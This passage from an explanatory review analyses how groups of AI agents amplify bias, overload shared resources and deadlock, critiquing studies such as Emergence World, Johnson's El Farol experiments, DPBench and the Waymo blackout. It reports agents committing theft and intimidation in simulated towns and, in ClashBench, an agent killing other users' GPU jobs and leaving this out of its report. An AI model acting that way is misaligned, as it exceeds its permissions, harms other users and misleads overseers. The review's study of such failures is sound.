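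The theory gives little reason to expect an effect from mixing such similar temperatures. In the two-option equation, replacing 1.5 with equal shares of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 changes the expected average choice by less than 0.001 in any one round. The observed reductions may therefore be due to chance or to something the equation leaves out. Mixing very low and very high temperatures would be a more informative test.

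### A mixed network that still amplified bias

Li and colleagues also combined GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in their fully connected network. After four iterations, answers were 1.44 times as uneven as at the start, compared with 2.04 times for GPT-4o-mini alone and 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

The mixed network's amplification factor lies between those of the two single-model networks, but its final bias may not. In the team's single-model versions of this network, the first agent had a Gini coefficient of about 0.09 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.26 with DeepSeek-R1. Multiplying by the factors above gives final values of about 0.18 and 0.31, so GPT-4o-mini amplified bias more but still ended up less biased. The mixed network would end at about 0.12, below both, if it started from GPT-4o-mini's level, and at about 0.37, above both, if it started from DeepSeek-R1's. The factors were published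 without error bars, so they support the claim that a mixed network can amplify bias but not a ranking of the three designs.

This result is compatible with Okawa's. Okawa's final figure averages over all the agents, so opposite leanings can cancel out. In Li and colleagues' network, a summariser reads the other agents' reasons before giving the final answer, and it can adopt one argument and strengthen it. Averaging also does not remove a tendency that all the agents share. If both models defer to earlier reasoning, as Li and colleagues suspect, replacing one with the other does not remove that tendency.

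### Agents in mixed company

Mixing may also change how the individual agents behave. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe five simulated towns in which agents lived for up to 15 days. The agents could talk, move about, search the internet and pass binding proposals with 70% of the vote. Each town had ten agents with the same set of roles. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software made some of these acts possible, and agents had to earn energy to survive. Four towns each ran on a single model and the fifth on a mixture. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the study, reports these results:

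| Town | Recorded crimes | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| Mixed | 352 | Crime levelled off when seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

Agents running Claude committed no crimes in their own town, but in the mixed town they turned to intimidation and theft. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. The company also suggests that the mixture may have partly restrained runaway escalation, but crime fell after most of the inhabitants had died, so the fall is poor evidence of restraint.

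The change in the Claude agents' behaviour has several possible explanations. They may have copied their neighbours, retaliated against them or taken what they needed because others had taken it first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run many mixed towns and vary one thing at a time, such as whether anyone attacked the Claude agents. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" and saw the same broad pattern, but its figures come from one run that it considers representative. Readers therefore can't judge how much the Claude agents' behaviour varied between runs.

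The company also has a commercial interest in the result. According to the trade publication Verdict, it builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses, and its chief executive used the study to argue for adding formally verified safeguards to AI models. The company says it does not present its findings as causal claims about the models. The study is a reason to test agents alongside the other agents they will work with, but it is weak evidence about the effects of mixing models in general.

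The voting records are more direct evidence on shared bias. Agents in the all-Claude town voted in favour 98% of the time across 58 proposals, while the mixed town had more dissent. This fits the idea that copies of a model agree too readily. However, agents in the all-Gemini and all-Grok towns also disagreed substantially, so a group doesn't need different models to disagree.

### When mixing should help

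Mixing models helps most when they seldom fail on the same questions, which a developer can test on the task at hand. If two models each fail on 20% of questions and their mistakes are independent, both should fail on about 4%. If both fail on nearly 20%, the second model adds almost nothing.

Where there is no right answer, mixing models can reduce shared bias only if the models lean in different directions. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, Phi and GPT-4o populations settled on opposite words from the pair {her, his}, so a mixture of the two might balance out. GPT-4o and Llama populations both preferred "African" over "White", so mixing those two probably wouldn't help. These are predictions, since the experiment did not mix models.

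The models should also be about equally accurate. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time and a developer adds two others that are each wrong 35% of the time. Even if all their mistakes are independent, the majority of the three is wrong about 21% of the time, so the first model would do slightly better alone.

Diversity is easiest to preserve if the agents answer separately and a vote or an average combines their answers. Once they read one another's answers, conformity can erase the differences gained by mixing models. If the agents work in a chain, the last one can overrule the rest.

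Some tasks need agents to behave alike. In the ambulance experiment, pairing models with different driving rules caused the failure. When agents compete for a scarce resource, however, identical choices can be the problem.

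## How agents overload a resource they share

AI agents often need the same limited resource, such as a charging station, a server or a human operator's attention. They overload it when their total demand in a round exceeds its capacity. Each agent does best by requesting the resource when the others don't, so making the same choice as the others, which the naming game rewards, is harmful here.

### The El Farol bar problem

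The economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of situation in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week, every customer decides whether to go. The bar is pleasant only if attendance stays within a certain limit. Customers can't consult one another, so each has to forecast attendance from past weeks.

When everyone acts on the same forecast, their actions make it wrong. Suppose 100 people would enjoy the bar if at most 60 came, and they all expect this week's attendance to match last week's. If 40 came last week, everyone expects room and all 100 go. The week after, everyone expects a crowd and nobody goes. A more sophisticated shared forecast would also fail, because all 100 would go whenever it predicted room and stay home whenever it predicted a crowd.

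Arthur's customers each keep several forecasting rules and follow whichever has worked best recently. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) explain that attendance hovers around the limit, with large fluctuations, because different customers use different rules. Challet and Zhang later simplified the problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win.

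### How often and how badly

Suppose seven agents share a resource with room for two, and in each round each agent independently requests it with probability 2/7. Average demand is then two requests per round, which equals capacity. The probability that *k* agents request the resource is C(7, *k*) × (2/7)^*k* × (5/7)^(7−*k*), which gives 9.5% for none, 26.6% for one and 31.9% for two. In the other 32% of rounds, the resource is overloaded. Across all rounds, an average of 0.46 requests per round exceed capacity.

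If the agents run the same model, see the same history and always make the same choice, but still ask in 2/7 of rounds, overloads become slightly rarer, at 29% of rounds. However, each overload now involves seven requests for two places, so the mean excess is 5 × 2/7 = 1.43 requests per round, about three times as high as before.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula for the variance of demand. If *N* agents each ask with probability *p*, and the choices of any two have correlation ρ, the variance is

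*N p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) ρ].

In the example it is 1.43 for independent agents and 10 for agents that move together. Mori and Johnson infer that correlation makes overload more likely when average demand equals capacity, but the example is an exception, because correlation makes both very low and very high demand more common. Whether the frequency or severity of overloads matters more depends on the resource. A resource that fails at any overload needs overloads to be rare, while one that slows down gradually can tolerate frequent small ones.

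### Seven small models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, put seven agents in such a game. They used six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that models of this size are realistic for cars or medical devices that must decide without a reliable internet connection. A round works as follows:

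1. Each model receives a string of digits, which are the numbers of agents that asked in recent rounds, and predicts the next digit.
2. A program outside the agent adds up the probabilities that the model gives to every number from zero up to the capacity. The sum, *f*, serves as the forecast that there will be room.
3. The agent asks with probability *p f* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), where *p* is its disposition. With *p* = 1 it follows the forecast, and with *p* = 0 it does the opposite.
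4. If demand fits the capacity, agents that asked gain a point and the others lose one. In an overload, those that held back gain a point and the others lose one.

The agents never see the capacity. Johnson compared five levels of what he calls sophistication:

| Level | Models | Agents adjust their dispositions | Agents sense and join groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
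| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically and simulated the other three, running 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at every capacity from one to six. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When capacity was above about 60% of that number, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads. The curves for all five levels crossed near the point where capacity was half the number of agents.

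Johnson concludes that making agents more sophisticated usually hurts when the resource they share is scarce and helps when it is plentiful. He recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations run "identical cheap firmware" in the cars.

### Why the simplest agents did best

The simplest agents did best under scarcity largely because Johnson set their average demand to match capacity. His table describes level 1 as identical language models, but the methods section defines it as agents that each ask for the resource at random, with probability *C*/*N*, the capacity divided by the number of agents. No language model is involved.

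To separate simplicity from this advantage, the same coin can be compared with a fair one, which ignores the capacity. The table gives the share of rounds in which seven independent agents overload the resource:

| Capacity | Coin set to *C*/7 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two rules are equally simple, yet their overload rates cross between capacities three and four, where the ratio of capacity to agents is about 0.5. When the capacity is one, the fair coin overloads the resource in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% Johnson reports for the sophisticated agents at level 5.

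The resemblance follows from the design, which at levels 4 and 5 spreads the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If all the models made the same forecast, average demand would start at 3.5 requests whatever that forecast was, because the agents that follow it and those that oppose it would cancel out. Johnson reports that demand stayed at around three to four even when more capacity was available. Demand at that level will usually exceed a capacity of two but rarely a capacity of five.

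The experiment therefore supports matching demand to capacity, but it doesn't show that less intelligent agents are safer. Nor does it support identical firmware in itself, since the identical agents that adjusted their dispositions did worst under scarcity. The cars in Johnson's example would need a random rule with its probability set to 2/7. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones and only continued a string of digits, without instructions or reasoning about the other agents.

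Johnson's finding that some individuals "profit handsomely" also depends on the scoring, which counts holding back during an overload as a win. At a capacity of one, level 5 agents that followed the forecast won 84.2% of rounds, but the system was overloaded in 91.5%, so most of these wins brought no access to the resource. An agent that never requested the resource would win even more often, as long as its absence didn't change the outcome.

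### What factions change

At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing factions of three and one outsider. Most of the models that followed the forecast ended up in one faction, and most of those that opposed it ended up in the other. The experiment's design partly produced these factions, because a program outside the models compared dispositions and moved agents between groups. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

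In a larger test with 15 agents, adding factions reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity ratio of 0.40 and increased them by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes the reduction to lower variance in demand. If seven agents all move together, the variance can grow in proportion to 7² = 49, but with factions of three, three and one it is limited to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19.

This explanation works for plentiful resources, where average demand is below capacity and wider swings cause more overloads. It fails under scarcity, where wider swings can cause fewer. Suppose average demand is 3.5 and capacity is two. If all seven agents follow one fair coin, they overload the resource in 50% of rounds. If the two factions and the outsider each follow their own coin, they overload it in 75%, because either faction alone exceeds capacity. The factions make the average overload smaller, but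 Johnson's main results are about how often overloads happen. Something other than lower variance, such as a change in average demand, must account for at least part of the improvement.

### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson tested whether large commercial models do better. Groups of three or four agents shared a capacity of one or two, with the same scoring as in Johnson's experiment. This time the prompts told the agents both the capacity and the number of players, and they showed attendance in the last five to ten rounds. There were 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. The main comparison used four agents and a capacity of two:

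| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Large models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |
| Small models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
| Coin set to *C*/*N* = 1/2 (calculated) | 31.3% |

Mori and Johnson call this a "model-size inversion", but they acknowledge that personality prompts and methods of adding randomness also varied between runs. They give no error bars for the comparison. Personality alone could easily produce a difference this large. When three large-model agents shared a resource with a capacity of one, overloads occurred in 25% of rounds if all the prompts described a cautious character and in 89% if they described an optimist.

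Another of their figures contradicts the 72.5% if both describe the same runs. They sorted agents by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in their large-model runs with four agents fell into a cluster whose members, on average, asked during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds. If 72.5% of rounds were overloads, at least three of the four agents asked in each of those rounds, so the average agent would have asked during an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

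The coin is also a demanding standard, because the scoring rewarded agents for asking more often than it does. With four agents and a capacity of two, asking wins if at most one other agent asks, whereas staying away wins only if all three others ask. If the others each ask half the time, asking wins in 50% of rounds and staying away in 12.5%. A selfish agent would therefore ask more often. The two options become equally good when everyone asks with the probability *p* that solves

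(1 − *p*)² (1 + 2*p*) = *p*³,

which is about 0.65. Overloads then occur in 57% of rounds, slightly more often than with the small models. Their gap from the coin is therefore about what self-interest would produce. The large models exceeded this level too, so incentives alone do not explain their result.

Mori and Johnson suspect that similar reasoning led the agents to ask at the same time, but their measurements give little support for this. They estimated that groups of three agents with a shared personality behaved like 2.88 to 2.98 independent agents, so the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. They warn that this measure can miss similarity among agents that nearly always ask. But such agents overload the resource because each asks too often, whether or not their choices are correlated. Mixing models can help when agents share a bias, but it would not solve this problem unless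 it also lowered average demand.

Counting overloads also does not detect agents that stop requesting the resource. About a quarter of the 154 agents requested it in only a fifth of rounds on average. Three of them went 100 rounds without ever getting it. If such an agent controlled a pump or a battery, the device would effectively be out of service, and an overload alarm would not reveal this.

### Five agents sharing a server

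Agents can also overload a resource by each asking for too much. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between two and eight units, and more power meant better work. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server reduced every agent's share according to

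amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)².

If all five agents ask for four units, each gets four, but if they all ask for eight, each gets two and half the server's capacity goes to waste.

The researchers tried three versions of the prompt. The first prioritised the agent's own quality, the second prioritised avoiding overload, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The server reported the reductions after every round. The second and third versions led to less waste than the first, but none prevented overload. Some agents kept their requests high and counted on the others to cut back.

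Under this formula, a selfish agent does best by asking for eight units, whatever the others do. Suppose four agents ask for four units each and the fifth asks for eight. The total is 24, so the fifth receives 5.6 units instead of four, while the others drop to 2.8. If the other four already ask for eight, an agent that cuts its own request to four falls from two units to 1.2. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompts isn't enough and that such systems may need hard limits. Their evidence against prompts comes from one penalty rule, under which an agent that asked for less also received less, and from only three repetitions of each version.

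### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many of the vehicles stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

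Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human operator for confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, and that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion.

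A queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose 20 operators each handle one request a minute from a fleet of cars. If ten requests arrive per minute, hardly any car waits. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes another 15 minutes to reach the front. The cars ran the same software and met the same unusual situation at the same time, so a cautious rule that works for one car led the fleet to send a surge of requests.

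Waymo's account supports this mechanism, but it gives no request counts or waiting times, so it doesn't show that the surge delayed every car or caused most of the stoppages. The Tech Portal's *Waymo resumes service after citywide power outage causes suspensions in SF* (2025) notes that Waymo hasn't disclosed how many operators it has on duty. The power cut also affected mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported, so some cars may have had trouble reaching an operator. Waymo blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled traffic lights, according to eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

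Public records suggest there were more than a few isolated delays. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes the remote support service as overloaded. It reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. These figures don't show how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer, and some were blocked by other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

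Later stoppages don't provide a second clear case of an overloaded resource:

- In Wuhan, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped, some of them in fast traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A passenger waited in vain for promised help, but that delay came after the car had already stopped.
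- On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck among crowds and closed roads after fireworks in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* mentions no shortage of remote operators.
- In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars blocked flooded streets, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reported. Here the water seems to have been the direct cause.

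These incidents show that many cars can fail at once for the same reason, such as a software fault or bad weather. Adding operators would help handle a surge of requests but would not necessarily prevent these failures.

### Publishing the capacity

The simplest remedy is to tell agents how much capacity there is and how many of them share it. In the example with seven agents and two places, overloads fall from 77% of rounds to 32% if each agent asks with probability 2/7 instead of 1/2. If overloads are dangerous, the agents can ask less often. At a probability of 1/7, overloads fall to 6.5% of rounds, but on average more than half the capacity goes unused.

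Information helps only if the agents use it to hold back. Mori and Johnson's agents knew both numbers and still asked too often, and the reports in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not end the overloads. Publishing the current number of free places can even make overloads more likely. If all seven agents see two free places and respond in the same way, they may all ask at once, like the customers who expect an empty bar.

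### Staggering access

Spreading requests over time helps when the resource can serve everyone, but not all at once. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although there was enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn. The researchers believe starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures, but they report no test of this. The agents also shared a single network proxy, which may have been the real bottleneck.

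Their remedy is a program between the agents and the provider. It limits how many requests are in progress, raises the limit slowly while responses are fast and halves it after an error. It also retries failed requests after a delay that doubles each time and includes a random part, because agents that all retry after the same delay would collide again.

In tests with 10 to 50 simulated agents, 73% to 100% failed without the program and 0% to 18% failed with it. This comparison makes the program look better than it is, because the agents without it gave up at the first error. When the researchers removed only the retries, 7 of 11 agents failed, and when they kept only the limit on simultaneous requests, 9 failed. Retrying was therefore essential, but the researchers didn't test whether agents that retried without the program would have done nearly as well. These tests used a simulated provider.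 In runs with real local models, the models queued requests without trouble, so the overload that the program is meant to prevent never occurred.

Waymo also staggered its cars' return to depots during the power cut. According to Smart Cities Dive, it told them to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. It later began a software update to give cars more information about regional power cuts, which could reduce the number of requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued instead for more capacity. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls on the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

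### Quotas and prices

A quota sets a fixed limit for each agent. If seven agents take turns in pairs, a resource with two places never overloads. A limit of four units per agent would have prevented every overload in Huang and colleagues' server experiment. The system has to enforce the limit, because an agent may ignore it. In one trial in *ClashBench* (2026), an agent that was short of GPU memory shut down two other users' training jobs and didn't mention this in its final report.

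Quotas waste capacity when agents' needs vary. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that instead takes memory back from idle agents on a crowded computer. In the developers' tests, batches of jobs took up to 5.5 times as long without limits as with the system. The paper also reports that, in one comparison, reserving a fixed amount of memory for each agent made jobs take nearly five times as long, because agents had to queue for memory that others had reserved.

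Prices are more flexible, because agents with a greater need can pay for more. Polenakis and colleagues model an El Farol bar that raises its price when it expects a crowd and offers discounts when it expects few customers. This can bring attendance closer to the best level, but a bar that sets prices only to maximise profit may charge so much that places stay empty. The researchers have not tested the model against real data. A price also affects an AI agent only if its budget or instructions make it limit its spending.

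In a small experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents each needed a single GPU for six hours and then for another four, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to help each other, each finish both stages and use up all the cheap hours. A fee of $80 per use made this alliance temporary, and the researchers counted fewer runs as monopolised.

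The fee did not solve the third agent's problem, however. In the order the researchers describe, the other two agents still used 16 cheap hours before its turn. The four that remained were too few for its first stage, which would have cost $900 at the higher price, and the agent had only $180.

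## How agents that hold and wait reach deadlock

Agents can block one another even when there is enough of a resource for all to take turns. In a deadlock, each agent holds something another needs and waits for something another holds. A deadlock lasts until some agent gives up what it holds, unlike an overload, which ends when demand falls.

### The dining philosophers

The standard example is a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set as an exam question in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose every philosopher picks up the left fork, waits for the right one, eats, and then puts both down. If all five pick up their left forks at the same moment, no forks remain on the table and everyone waits forever, even though five forks are enough for two philosophers to eat at once.

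A deadlock like this needs four conditions at once:

- Exclusive use: only one philosopher can hold a fork at a time.
- Holding while waiting: a philosopher keeps the first fork while waiting for the second.
- No forced release: nobody can take a fork out of another's hand.
- A circle of waiting: each philosopher waits for the next one round the table, and the last waits for the first.

Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. A waiter who hands out both forks or none removes the second condition. A fixed order of picking up forks removes the fourth. Suppose the forks are numbered from 1 to 5 and everyone picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four philosophers still start on the same side as before, but the one sitting between forks 5 and 1 now has to start with fork 1, which a neighbour also wants. One of those two gets no fork, fork 5 stays on the table,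 and the philosopher holding fork 4 can take it and eat.

The rule works for any number of agents and resources. In a circle of waiting, every agent would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one. The numbers would then have to rise at every step around the circle and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

*OptiMA* (2025), a framework for building multi-agent systems, applies this rule to software components that only one task can use at a time. Each task locks the components it needs in ascending order of ID number. The rule is awkward for an agent that discovers what it needs as it works. If it holds components 3 and 5 and then needs 2, it must release both and start again.

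### Why identical agents are prone to deadlock

The philosophers block at the first step only if all of them reach to the same side. If two neighbours reach for the same fork, one of them gets nothing and another fork stays free. Suppose each of *N* agents reaches left with probability *q* and right otherwise. The probability of an immediate block is then

*q*^*N* + (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If each agent chooses left or right by a fair coin toss, the chance that the group blocks at the first step is 1/16 for five agents and 1/512 for ten. Identical agents that always reach left are certain to block. A slight individual bias can make blocking much more likely if the sampling temperature is low. Five agents that reach left 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 block at the first step in about 7% of cases. At a temperature of 0.1, the same agents reach left 88% of the time and block in 53% of cases.

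To avoid blocking, the philosophers need to do different things, although nothing in their situation tells them apart.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seats language models at this table. All the agents in a group run the same model. At each timestep, an agent learns which forks it holds and whether the forks beside it are free, then chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. The prompt explains the puzzle and asks the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. Agents that eat release both forks automatically one timestep later. An episode lasts up to 30 timesteps.

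The table gives the results for five agents that could not exchange messages. The results come from 20 episodes per condition for the first three models and 30 for the rest.

| Agents | Deadlocks, acting at once (95% interval) | Meals per timestep, acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47%) | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74%) | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86%) | 0.437 | 25% |
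| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97%) | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random play | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0.303 | 0% |

When the agents acted at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than agents that chose their actions at random, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with that of random play. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to "convergent reasoning", in which agents act alike because they think alike. In one episode, three GPT-5.2 agents all reasoned that a consistent order would help, and each reached for its right fork first. This was only part of the textbook solution, which ranks the forks themselves. If every agent takes its right fork first, each can end up holding one fork and waiting for its neighbour's. The prompt did not number the forks, so the agents would have had to agree on numbers before they could apply the correct solution.

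The transcript supports this explanation but covers only one episode. Groups that mix different models would test the explanation better, because agents that reason differently should block less often.

Taking turns ended the deadlocks for three of the five models, since each agent could see what the previous one had done. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of taking turns. Groups served far fewer meals per timestep in this mode, which suggests that only one agent acted in each timestep. If so, each agent made about six decisions per episode instead of 30, and the group had fewer chances to deadlock. Agents that acted at random also had no deadlocks when they took turns, so avoiding deadlock in this mode takes no skill.

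### What the prompts changed

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested variations meant to reduce deadlock in Gemini, the model that deadlocked most. They ran each variation 20 times with five agents acting at once, except for the default prompt and the single message, which they ran 30 times.

| Variation | Deadlocks | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 90% | 0.146 |
| Rules only, with no goals | 100% | 0 |
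| Memory of the last five timesteps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One message sent with each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before each action | 5% | 0.532 |
| Predict the neighbours first | 5% | 0.585 |
| Wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed order | 0% | 0.733 |

The fixed-order prompt told even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. Like numbering the forks, this breaks the circle because the agents no longer all start on the same side. At a table of five, a full circle could still form, but only if all three even-numbered agents or both odd-numbered agents broke the rule. The result therefore shows that Gemini can follow an instruction that makes deadlock almost impossible, but it gives little evidence about whether the agents could work out such a rule themselves.

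This prompt also produced the most meals, 22 in every episode, but the agents got unequal shares. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the prompt scored 0.409, compared with 0.568 for random play. A fixed rule may favour the same seats every time, as giving disputed forks to the lower-numbered agent does.

The random-delay prompt was an instruction to sometimes wait one or two turns before grabbing a free fork, especially early on. It prevented deadlock, but the group ate slightly less than with random play. It may have worked partly because agents simply reached for forks less often.

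A third prompt was based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think or intend. It told each agent to predict its neighbours' actions, then choose an action that would avoid a conflict even if they reasoned in the same way. Deadlocks fell from 90% to 5%, and the group ate about twice as much as with random delays. Although the agents were identical, they ate too often to have usually made the same predictions and all waited together. The prompt also advised agents to wait if everyone was likely to grab a fork at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from predicting and how much from this hint.

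With only 20 episodes, a result of 0% is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%, so the experiment cannot rank the successful prompts by safety. But the same model deadlocked every time or never, depending on a few lines of instructions, so the rates in the comparison of models describe each model under one particular prompt.

### Why one message failed and three rounds worked

Messages helped Gemini only when the agents exchanged them before acting. In the one-message condition, an agent sends its message together with its action, and its neighbours read it one timestep later. By then, a warning such as "I will take my left fork" describes something that has already happened. Among the other models, deadlocks rose from 25% to 65% with GPT-5.2 and from 76.7% to 93.3% with Llama, while the rates for Claude and Grok changed slightly in opposite directions.

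Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested only this kind of message in their February 2026 preprint, and concluded that communication does not solve the problem. They also found that GPT-5.2 agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. But in later tests with Gemini, where agents had three rounds to discuss their plans before each action, none of the 20 episodes ended in deadlock. An agent could learn that its neighbours also planned to reach left, change its plan and tell them so while all the forks were still on the table.

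The comparison changes both the number of discussion rounds and their timing. Testing a single round before the agents act would show whether timing alone is enough. It might not be, because agents that all announce "left" could see each other's announcements and all switch to "right". A second round would reveal that collision before they acted.

### Does a recorded deadlock last?

DPBench records a deadlock and stops the episode as soon as every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork, on the assumption that no agent will let go. That assumption holds in Dijkstra's puzzle, where the philosophers never put down a fork before eating. But the agents in DPBench can release their forks at any time, so some of these deadlocks might have ended one timestep later.

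If randomly playing agents choose each of the four actions with equal probability, the chance that at least one of five puts down its fork at the next step is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Most of the deadlocks recorded under random play would therefore have been momentary. Language models may hold their forks for longer, but measuring this would require letting the episodes continue after a deadlock.

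Releasing forks does not guarantee progress either. If all five agents put their forks down together and then all reach left again, they are in a livelock, a state in which agents keep reacting to one another without getting anything done (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025).

Some models may be slower to put down a fork than others. Claude deadlocked in 60% of episodes even when agents took turns, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute to a strong tendency to choose "wait". They think a different prompt or a higher temperature would probably reduce the rate. Such an agent might also keep waiting while holding a fork, so its deadlocks could last longer than those among agents that act at random.

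When its agents acted simultaneously, Claude deadlocked in 55% of episodes, about four times as often as random play, but it served more meals per timestep (0.455 compared with 0.303). Random agents avoid deadlock partly because they often wait or put down forks they need. Agents that reach for forks more readily eat more but run a greater risk of blocking. Whether Claude or random play does better depends on whether a deadlock is permanent. The meal rate counts only the timesteps before an episode stops, so it leaves out the meals that a lasting deadlock would have prevented.

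The fairness score has a similar weakness. With the rules-only prompt, no agent ever ate, and the group received a perfect score because every agent had the same number of meals.

Tests of self-driving cars use a more direct definition of deadlock. *STCLocker* (2025) draws a graph with an arrow from each stopped car to any other car whose intended path conflicts with its own, and reports a deadlock when the arrows form a loop. This method can detect a deadlock among a few cars while the rest of the traffic keeps moving. Researchers would still have to check how long the loop lasts to know whether the cars could resolve it themselves.

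### Why ten agents deadlocked less

With ten agents at the table and the default prompt, Gemini deadlocked in only 10% of episodes and Llama in 16.7%. Deadlock is harder to reach at this size because all ten agents must hold a fork on the same side to form a full circle. The deadlock rate for agents playing at random, which cannot coordinate, also fell from 13.3% to 0%, so the lower rates need not reflect better coordination.

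A rough calculation shows that the size of the table could explain all of Gemini's improvement. If the chance of blocking is the same in each of 30 timesteps, a 90% chance overall means about 7.4% per timestep. If the agents mostly favour the same side and choose independently, doubling their number squares the chance per timestep, to about 0.55%. Over 30 timesteps, this gives a total of 15%, well within the uncertainty around the observed 10%. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 6.5%, so its agents did worse than expected from the size of the table.

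The calculation assumes that the risk is spread across the episode. If nearly all the five-agent deadlocks happened at the first step, squaring 90% would give 81% for ten agents, and the observed 10% would need another explanation. The simpler account seems more likely, because agents at the larger table were no more efficient once nothing blocked the group. Each Gemini agent ate 0.111 meals per timestep at the table of ten, exactly as many as in the five-agent groups that avoided deadlock by talking for three rounds.

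Larger groups are not necessarily safer. At the round table, deadlock occurs only when all the agents are waiting on one another in a circle, but in a code repository any two agents can block each other if each holds a file the other needs. Five agents form 10 possible pairs and ten form 45, so in such a system the risk may well grow with the size of the group.

### Code repositories

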